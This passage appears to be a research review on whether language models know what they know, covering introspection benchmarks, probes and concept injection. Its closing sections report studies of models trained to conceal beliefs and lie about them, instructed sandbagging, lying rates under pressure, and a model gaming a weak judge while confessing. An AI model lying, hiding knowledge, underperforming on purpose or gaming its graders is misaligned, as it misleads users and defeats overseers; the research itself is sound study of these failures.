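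The models' written reasoning suggests why. In the tests of wording and context, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned that a certain kind of sentence is absurd unless someone is reading it aloud, but not what asserting something requires of a speaker. The models apply the rule without working out what the speaker believes.

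The mismatch supports this conclusion more strongly than the mentions of Moore do, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict. But in four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the listener agreed with the speaker in every situation. A listener also has to explain an odd sentence somehow, and may choose a situation in which the sentence is still odd, but less odd than in the others.

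A bigger limitation for the introspection axioms is that every question was about Robin. The study did not test how the models describe their own beliefs or whether they make Moorean statements about themselves.

### "Do I believe that?"

To describe its knowledge consistently, a model has to distinguish whether p is true from whether someone believes p. KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions, tests this with the user's beliefs. The user states a belief and then asks about it: "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even when X is false.

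*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) covers 24 models, up from 15 in the first version of the study in October 2024. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. On average, newer models, meaning those released since GPT-4o in May 2024 according to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), confirmed 62.6% of users' false beliefs, compared with 52.5% for older ones. These newer models scored 95% on other people's false beliefs ("Mary believes that…").

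The 95% shows that these models can understand that someone believes something false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) argues that models struggle with first-person beliefs because of task confusion, in which the model checks whether X is true instead of answering the question about the user. Nguyen and Salim tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models confirmed true beliefs 28 points more often than false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and the models did 14 points better on false claims than on true ones. Task confusion would explain the reversal, because a model that finds X to be true will tend to deny that the user doubts it.

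The models confirmed 25.1% of the false claims when they fact-checked the claim in their written reasoning, and 75.8% when they did not. To test whether fact-checking causes the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade it. The table shows how often the models answered correctly under each instruction when the claim was false.

| Wording | No instruction | Required | Allowed | Forbidden |
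|---|---|---|---|---|
| I believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| I vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| I am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| I seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

One instruction removed more than half of the errors for ordinary expressions of belief, but the models still failed to confirm about a fifth of the false beliefs expressed this way. Weakening the model's attention to the claim raised the share of false beliefs that Llama 3.1 8B confirmed from 59% to 71%, but had little or no clear benefit in the other nine models. Neither study covers the leading closed models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains in them.

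KaBLE does not measure what a model knows about itself, but task confusion could easily spoil the three-question test. A model that responds to "I believe that X" by checking whether X is true may also treat "Do you know that you know the capital?" as a question about the capital. Researchers would need to state that the question is about the model's knowledge, and check how much this changes its replies.

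### Do stated probabilities fit together?

The derivation of Moore's paradox assumed that the agent's beliefs are consistent. The probability axioms allow a finer test of this assumption. For instance, the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and "p and q" cannot be more probable than p. Researchers can check whether a model follows these rules without knowing which statements are true.

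Keyi Li, Yihao He and Quanyi Li (2026), whose paper shares the main title *Beyond Calibration* with Kale's, tested Qwen3.8-27B and TypeSafe's Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. In a typical item, the labels were that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, the researchers asked whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was *not* correct, which gave 480 pairs of questions. Here "yes" means a probability above 0.5.

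| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

If a probability above 0.5 counts as belief, answering "yes" to both a statement and its negation violates axiom D. Answering "no" to both doesn't violate D, because an agent may believe neither, but it still breaks the probability axioms. Chance explains little of Jev's inconsistency, which averaged about five times what variation between identical requests would produce.

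Qwen leaned towards "no" by one measure and towards "yes" by the other, so at least some of the inconsistency comes from how the researchers extracted the probabilities. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, note more generally that a violation can occur either because the model's beliefs are inconsistent or because the method of measuring them is inaccurate.

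Newer and larger models do better on some rules. Li, He and Li cite a finding that GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1 almost perfectly. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated "p and q" as more probable than p, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. But each of the five broke a less familiar rule in 28% to 33% of cases. The rule is that a probability should keep moving in the same direction as a relevant factor grows stronger. Psychology textbooks often describe the mistake of rating "p and q" above p, so models may have learned to avoid it much as they learned about Moorean sentences.

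*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven leading models follow the law of total probability. For example, if a model assigns a 60% chance to a storm, and a flight delay has a 90% chance with a storm and a 20% chance without one, the model should put the overall chance of a delay at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the best and worst models. Persistent incoherence on an item was a sign that the model was wrong about it, so these checks can help find errors.

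Most of these tests concern probabilities about the world. Matta, Naphade and Zou apply the axioms to a model's confidence in its own answers, which is closer to introspection. Suppose a model has to identify Burkina Faso's capital before it can name the city's mayor. Its confidence that it can name the mayor should equal its confidence that it can identify the city multiplied by its confidence that it can name the mayor given the right city, so it should never be more confident about the mayor than about the city. If it is 90% confident of the first step and 50% confident of the second, it should be 45% confident overall.

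A model can pass such tests without knowing anything. If Jev had given every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3, it would have satisfied every rule in the experiment, but its answers would have contained no information about any item. KnowRL rewards a model for agreement among its own judgments, so it may also reward judgments that are consistent but uninformative.

### Answering and checking

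Models also contradict answers they have already given. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing and checking formal proofs, which a program can grade step by step. The models often wrote proofs containing a faulty step, then correctly rejected the same step when it was shown to them alone. For example, a model might infer "not q" from "p or q" and "p" in a long proof, but judge the inference invalid when asked about it separately. Even the best models were often inconsistent in this way, including on tasks where they scored well.

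A model may write the invalid step without assessing it, just as people make slips in algebra that they would spot at once in someone else's work. If so, the knowledge that the step is invalid is available to the model but does not affect what it writes, and the model need not believe both that the step is valid and that it is not.

Agreement between answering and checking is not always good, either. A model that endorsed everything it wrote would be perfectly consistent, but its checks would catch no errors. When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to check its trivia answers, it endorsed most of the wrong ones too.

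### Reasoning about introspection and having it

A model can reason correctly about introspection without having much of it. It may prove that axioms T and 5 imply axiom 4, or explain Moore's paradox, and still misjudge which capitals it knows. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* found that GPT-4, a 2023 model, beat adults at sixth-order inferences, which involve six nested states of mind, as in "I think that you believe that she knows…". So even some older models could follow a sentence like "you know that you know the capital". But the test was about characters in stories, and the text contained everything the model needed.

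Conversely, a program that looks up capitals in a stored list is always right about what the list contains, although it cannot reason about knowledge.

A model's statements about itself are hard to place between these two cases. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a model says "I am uncertain about this answer", it may be repeating what people write in similar situations instead of monitoring its own state. According to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), models may not separately assess their own answers unless someone asks them to. The same doubt would apply to replies to "Do you know that you know?" A model trained on philosophy might always say yes after claiming to know something, because its training text includes the claim that knowledge implies knowing that one knows.

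One way to tell the difference is to change what the model knows. Fu and colleagues did this at the second level and found that training models on facts often made them less accurate at judging what they knew. Researchers could do the same with all three questions. If a model learns a new capital and its second- and third-level replies change for that country but not for others, general beliefs about knowledge cannot explain the change.

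## Can a model report on itself better than an outside observer can?

On some narrow tasks, a model predicts or detects things about itself that other models miss, but on many others an observer with the same evidence does just as well. The introspection axioms do not require such an advantage, because they concern what an agent knows and not how it finds out.

### Clues that anyone can see

A model could judge its own knowledge fairly accurately just from how hard each question looks. A leading model that says it knows the capital of France is almost certainly right, but anyone could predict this because the question is easy. Anyone could also predict that the model does not know how many coins a stranger has in their pocket.

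Even a model's report about its own settings can work this way. Temperature controls how randomly software picks each token. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan found that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study that explains how. A model usually reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. Another model that saw the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as accurately.

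To show that a model has privileged access, researchers need a fact that the model can report and an observer cannot work out. The result depends on the observer's evidence. Aoki and colleagues define privileged access relative to an observer who has only the model's input and output texts. Other researchers also train the observer on thousands of examples of the model's behaviour, which makes the test harder for the model to pass.

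### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this harder kind of test. They asked models to predict a property of a response without first writing it. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its reply would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would reply "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

The experiment compared two models:

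1. The researchers trained model 1 on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, so that it learned to predict properties of its responses.
2. They trained model 2 on the same number and mix of examples, also about model 1.
3. They tested how well each one predicted model 1's behaviour on kinds of prompt that were not in the training.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. Likewise, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. If model 1 had relied only on patterns in the examples, model 2 should have done about as well. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

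Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o version that had learned to predict itself by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model's own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

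The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. In the "Mount" example, the model would work out "Fuji" in its middle layers and then extract the second letter in later ones. This would also explain why the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of a response, the main character of a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review. A model cannot, for example, compute a whole story before producing its first token.

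The advantage also disappeared for a behaviour that matters in practice, giving in to pressure from a user. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether hints or doubts such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. The training also did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge.

Predicting whether one will answer a question correctly is also a form of self-prediction, but it is harder in one respect. Whether "Ouagadougou" is correct depends on the world as well as on the model's response, while the second letter of "Fuji" depends only on the response. According to Binder and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) compared models' predictions of their own knowledge with predictions by other models, and the results were mixed but generally positive.

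### Comparing similar models

A model might predict itself best only because no other model in the experiment closely resembles it. Song, Mahowald and Hu controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) by including very similar models, such as two that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". To measure a model's grammatical knowledge directly, they recorded which sentence in each pair it gave a higher probability and by how much. They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly its replies favoured one sentence.

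If models can introspect, model A's replies should track A's own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. The replies tracked other models' probabilities more closely the more those models resembled A, but A had no additional advantage in tracking its own. A second experiment, on which word is more likely to come next, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

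The models were usually right about grammar by both measures, so they had understood the questions. But once the researchers allowed for chance, the two measures agreed only about a quarter as much as they could have. A model seems to use partly different knowledge to judge a sentence than to assign probabilities to its words.

This is consistent with Binder and colleagues, whose models were also poor at predicting themselves before training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence against Song and colleagues' conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*. They asked leading models, without training them to predict themselves, questions such as which word would come fifth in their response. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the models compared, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, included no near-twins, so similarity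 could explain the result.

Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. But asking for a prediction may simply have made the model weigh the dilemma more carefully, which doesn't require introspection.

### What would change the model's behaviour?

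*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested a more practical kind of self-prediction, whether models could predict how an edit to a prompt would cause their behavior to change. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min", stating the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

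The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and trained models on the results, which made the models much better at predicting how new edits would affect their own behaviour. To test whether privileged access had helped, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples about Qwen, then trained fresh copies of both on the same number about Llama. In both cases, the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and was given only the conversation and the proposed edit, predicted about as well as either.

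Belinda Li and colleagues had found privileged access in the same pair of models on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or a model may have to learn the general pattern of its behaviour before any private signal improves its predictions, which takes more data when the behaviour is more varied. If the second explanation is right, more training might reveal an advantage.

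### Where models disagree

These experiments compare what models say, but probes allow a more direct comparison. Researchers can train one probe on a model's own hidden states and another on a different model's hidden states for the same questions, then see which better predicts whether the first model will answer correctly. Ashuach and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using three sets of factual questions and two of math problems. They recorded the hidden states at the end of each question, before the model began to answer.

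Across all the questions, a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict whether it would be right better than another model's did. Gemma's hidden states often best predicted whether Qwen or Llama would be right. The probes may therefore detect only how hard a question is, which any capable model can represent.

But the comparison could hide a private signal. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Suppose a probe could predict perfectly whether Gemma would answer each of 1,000 factual questions correctly. The same predictions would be right for Llama about 800 times, even though the probe had no information about Llama. If Llama's states contained a similar private signal about Llama, the two probes might look almost equally good.

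Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the probe on the model's own states now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. The table shows the gain in AUROC, averaged over layers, in a version of the test that also includes the larger Qwen3-32B.

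| Model | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Nine of the 12 factual comparisons in this version were statistically significant. There was no advantage in mathematics, and the outside probes often did better on the second set of problems.

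The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense because whether a model can solve a problem depends largely on the problem's structure, which is available to any model. Whether it can name the director of an obscure film depends more on what it retained from training. For facts, the own-state advantage was absent in the earliest layers, appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving the fact.

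The advantage is small, however. The published figures imply that the own-state probes had AUROCs of about 0.5 to 0.57 on the factual questions in the table, at best slightly better than guessing. Questions on which models disagree tend to be ones they can barely answer, so success is hard to predict from any source. The test may also make the outside probes look worse than they are. A probe on Gemma's states may have learned to treat signs that Gemma will succeed as signs that Llama will, which is always wrong on these questions because one model succeeds where the other fails. Still, this could happen only if Gemma's states contained a signal about Gemma's own success, which would also be private information.

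### Concept injection

Researchers can create private information instead of looking for it. In *concept injection*, they change a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it detects a change. The input text stays the same, so an observer cannot detect the change by reading it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tried this on several Claude models. To find a vector for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the vector to its hidden states in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, because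 a model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own words.

At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make it say yes more often, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting any thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

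In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply as if Claude had written it. When asked about the word, Claude normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into Claude's earlier hidden states, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so Claude's answer must have depended partly on its earlier states.

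Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report on its state must be accurate. The report must depend causally on that state, and this dependence must not run through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, instead of just putting the state into words. A model that says "love" because researchers have pushed it towards that word fails the fourth condition. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that Claude meets this condition.

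The most capable models did best at this task, but greater capability may not improve self-knowledge in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what twelve models said about their own behaviour with predictions made from an outside view, and found that more capable models did no better.

### Noticing that something is unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must establish both privileged access and what they call *second-order computation*, in which the model represents its own representations and bases its report on the result. They illustrate the difference with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state grow too large. The rule could detect injections reliably, using information no outside reader has, but it does not represent the state as its own or as anything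 else.

Some apparent successes do not establish privileged access. In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Models did this well. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the word vectors that enter the first layer, and the classifiers did at least as well as the models. When the researchers instead based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label.

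Concept injection does provide privileged access, but "someone altered my hidden states" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate these claims, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the hidden states alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from concept injection.

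This weakens the claim that the models detect injections specifically. They may still detect that their own state is unusual, because an odd prompt also produces an unusual state. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they conclude only that these tests fail to show introspection, not that models lack it.

Models that detect an injected concept also seem to have little information about *which* concept it was. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies but named the right concept in 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

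When the models guessed wrong, they fell back on common, concrete words. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partly identified the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. The correct guesses may simply come from the injection pushing the model to talk about the concept.

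Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether injections make a model agree to strange claims. At one setting, Qwen reported the feeling of having hands 29% of the time, and at many layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. But at some layers it reported its own injections more often than it agreed to any of the strange claims, so they conclude that some of its detection is real.

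The model may know that some concept was injected without knowing which one. In the notation used earlier for questions, with x standing for a concept, it may have K∃x(x was injected) without ∃x K(x was injected). Even perfect detection would not test either introspection axiom, because an injected concept is not something the model knows about the world.

### Training reports to depend on the state

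If models do not report their internal states reliably, developers might train them to, but a model could then learn to give accurate reports without using the state it is reporting. Suppose a neuron, one of the units that make up each layer, is usually active when the text mentions money. A model could learn to report high activity whenever it reads "bank" or "price". The reports would be accurate on ordinary text even though they did not depend on the neuron.

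Tang, Kim and colleagues call this *causal bypass* in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026). They describe training hundreds of small models to report internal values, such as the activity of one neuron while the model read one word. They then replaced the neuron's value with a random one and left the text unchanged. A report that depends on the neuron should follow the new value.

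After ordinary training, the reports were accurate for natural values but mostly failed this test. The main exceptions were early-layer neurons at words close to the question about them. For late-layer neurons at earlier words, the reports were no better than chance once the researchers replaced the value. The training rewarded accurate reports, and for most neurons the models learned an easier way to produce them.

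The remedy was to make such replacements during training as well. The models learned to minimise a combined error:

total error = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + β × (change in the model's ordinary predictions)

The weight w balances the two kinds of report, and the last term discourages training from changing the model's other behavior. The text gives no clue to a random replacement, so a model can reduce the second error only by using the neuron itself. With this method, reports became much more accurate on replaced values, especially in the middle layers, and stayed about as accurate on natural ones. They also remained more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali.

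The models could report on words at positions they had not seen in training, but not on new neurons or layers. Each additional neuron needed its own training data. For neurons, the reports came from a small component that converts the last layer's hidden state into a number, and Tang and colleagues concede that one could call the result just a probe. They aimed for causal dependence and do not claim second-order computation.

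*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed models through training and found that they learned to make decisions long before they could accurately report how they made them, and that their reports then improved sharply. A model that fails a test of introspection early in training could therefore pass it later.

### What the axioms require

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. This is a problem for anyone who wants models to report on their hidden states, but it matters less for the axioms.

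Epistemic logic defines knowledge by which worlds an agent can rule out, regardless of how it does so. If a model concludes that it knows the capital of Burkina Faso, that conclusion can count as KKp whether the model based it on the wording of the question, a table of its past results, or its hidden states.

Privileged access compares what the model knows (K_M) with what an observer knows (K_O). Axiom 4 requires that if the model knows p, it knows that it knows p (if K_M p, then K_M K_M p). The model has privileged access to this knowledge if K_M K_M p is true but K_O K_M p is false, meaning that the observer does not know that the model knows p. Axiom 4 does not require privileged access, since it would still hold if every observer knew exactly what the model knew.

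Philosophers also disagree about whether people need a special way to know their own mental states. As Singh and colleagues summarise the debate, some hold that people inspect these states with a kind of inner sense or with thoughts about them. Peter Carruthers argues that people infer their own states much as they infer other people's. Alex Byrne argues that a person can answer "Do I believe p?" just by considering whether p is true.

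Byrne's method would suit a language model, which could decide whether it knows the capital by trying to recall it. The self-simulation that Binder and colleagues propose is similar. Observers can't use this method to learn what the model believes unless they share its beliefs, so it gives the model an advantage over them without any second-order computation. But the method tests for belief, which can be false, rather than for knowledge.

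### Where inference runs out

A model could judge fairly accurately what it knows by using only evidence that an outside observer also has. For example, a model that can answer 600 of 1,000 questions might decide whether it knows each answer purely by how well known the subject is.

| Subject | Questions | Can answer | Cannot answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 400 | 392 | 8 | "I can answer" |
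| Fairly well known | 300 | 180 | 120 | "I can answer" |
| Obscure | 300 | 28 | 272 | "I cannot answer" |

The model correctly identifies 572 of the 600 questions it can answer (95%) and 272 of the 400 it can't (68%). An observer who had seen its past results could do exactly as well.

The 300 questions in the middle group look alike, so the model can't infer from a question whether it knows the answer. It has to give them all the same verdict or choose at random. Saying yes to all of them produces 120 illusions, and saying no produces 180 omissions. To satisfy both axioms, the model needs a signal that distinguishes the facts it retained from the ones it did not, and for an obscure fact this signal may exist only in its hidden states. Ashuach and colleagues tested fairly similar questions and found a weak private signal.

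Inference also fails when the evidence is out of date. A new model's training text mostly describes earlier models, which may have known less. Further training can also change what a model knows without changing how hard a question looks. This might partly explain why training models on facts made most of them worse at judging their own knowledge in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Binder and colleagues' models partly kept up with changes in their own behaviour, but only for short responses and only after training in self-prediction.

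Both routes fail on false associations, because the question looks easy and, as Cheang and colleagues found, the hidden states give little sign of the error. If a model has learned the wrong capital for Burkina Faso, an observer with an atlas can tell better than the model can whether the model knows the capital.

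## Which failures matter for honesty and for oversight?

A model that has learned the wrong capital for Burkina Faso will mislead anyone who asks, but it is not lying, because it says what it believes. Such illusions of knowledge are usually the most harmful failure of introspection for people who rely on a model's reports about what it knows. Omissions do less harm, but they are hard to tell apart from deliberate concealment.

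### Misleading without lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes and that the speaker wants the listener to accept as true. By this definition, false reports about one's own knowledge can arise in three ways:

| The model's state | What it says | Is it lying? |
|---|---|---|
| It has the wrong answer and thinks it knows | "I know the capital" | No, it misleads sincerely |
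| It has the right answer but cannot tell that it knows | "I don't know the capital" | No, it under-reports innocently |
| It has the right answer and knows that it knows | "I don't know the capital" | Yes, although its introspection is working |

A model can be honestly mistaken about whether it knows something only if one of the introspection axioms fails. If a model satisfies axiom 4, then whenever it knows p, it also knows, and therefore believes, that it knows p, so it contradicts its own belief if it says "I don't know". If it satisfies axiom 5, it always knows when it does not know p, so it contradicts its own belief if it falsely claims to know p.

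A model that has learned that guessing is rewarded may state an answer it neither believes nor disbelieves. If the answer is false, it is neither a lie nor a sincere mistake. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech made without regard for whether it is true. DeVilling blames training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer confident answers. Even a well-calibrated model can mislead in this way. In DeVilling's example, a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, but it states all 50 as fact, so users never see how confident it was.

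### When a lie sounds like a mistake

A model that knows a capital but replies "I don't know the capital" may be unable to tell that it knows, or it may be hiding what it knows. Researchers can't tell which from the reply alone.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it is lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something about themselves. One of them assumes that every user is female. It chose feminine word endings when a user asked for a French translation. When a user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then replied that it had no information about the user's gender. This denial is a lie even if the model's belief is false, because the model thinks it has the information.

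Written reasoning can be misleading, though, and the researchers had trained the models on examples of this reasoning, so they checked whether the belief also affected unfamiliar tasks that did not ask about it directly. The models built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the gender they had learned to assume in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%. In an earlier set of models by other researchers, the "female" version still assumed the user was male 23% of the time, so it is less clear what that model believed.

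Automated lie detectors did poorly on the 13 models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. When models lied only because a prompt told them to, three detectors that used hidden states or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI model that read the tested models' reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the models' beliefs. They had removed responses in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

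The honest replies in this test came from questions about things the model did not know, such as the user's age. The test therefore compared lies with real ignorance. It leaves open whether a detector could tell a lie from an innocent omission.

Varying whether the model has a reason to hide the answer might help distinguish concealment from error. If a model denies knowing the capital only when the prompt gives it such a reason, it is more likely to be concealing what it knows. If it denies knowing in every setting, yet names the right city whenever asked for it, it is probably mistaken about what it knows. Neither pattern is conclusive, because changing the prompt can also change a model's judgment of what it knows, as unrelated words did in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

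*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a principle from psychological tests for faked impairments. On forced-choice questions, people who don't know the answers score at chance, so anyone who scores far below chance must be using the right answers to avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right, and gets 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A model that knows the answers without realising it should score well above 25. But when researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a score near chance does not prove ignorance.

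### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, distinguishes lies from factual errors. In each of its 1,500 examples, the researchers put a model in a situation that encourages a false statement, such as writing a press release for a company with something to hide. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times without any pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, so a model can be inaccurate but honest.

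The researchers tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements, its admissions and denials of lying matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. The model could usually recognise its own lies, but possibly by rereading the conversation, as an outside observer could.

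Scores have since risen. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples, the best models avoid lying about 96% of the time. Evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief also count toward this score. According to Scale Labs, these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. The forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* points out that a model could therefore improve its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent.

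MASK also doesn't penalize pretending not to know, the lie that matters most for introspection. According to a forum announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*, the benchmark counts lies of omission as evasion, so a model that knows the capital and pretends not to would lose no points for honesty.

Researchers can make a model more honest by changing its hidden states. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), this raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%. The gains were largest on widely known facts and on facts supplied in the prompt, where the model already had the truth available.

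### Training models to confess

Developers can also reward models for admitting what they did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers a request and then writes a separate report on whether the answer followed its instructions and where it was unsure. Another model scores the report only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn a second one for admitting it cheated.

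Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why training a model to confess could work even with an imperfect judge. If the judge accepts false denials half the time and honest confessions more often than that, confessing earns more reward on average. Honest confessions should also be easy to verify, because the model can show exactly what it did. OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to satisfy the judge without following its instructions, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all such failures.

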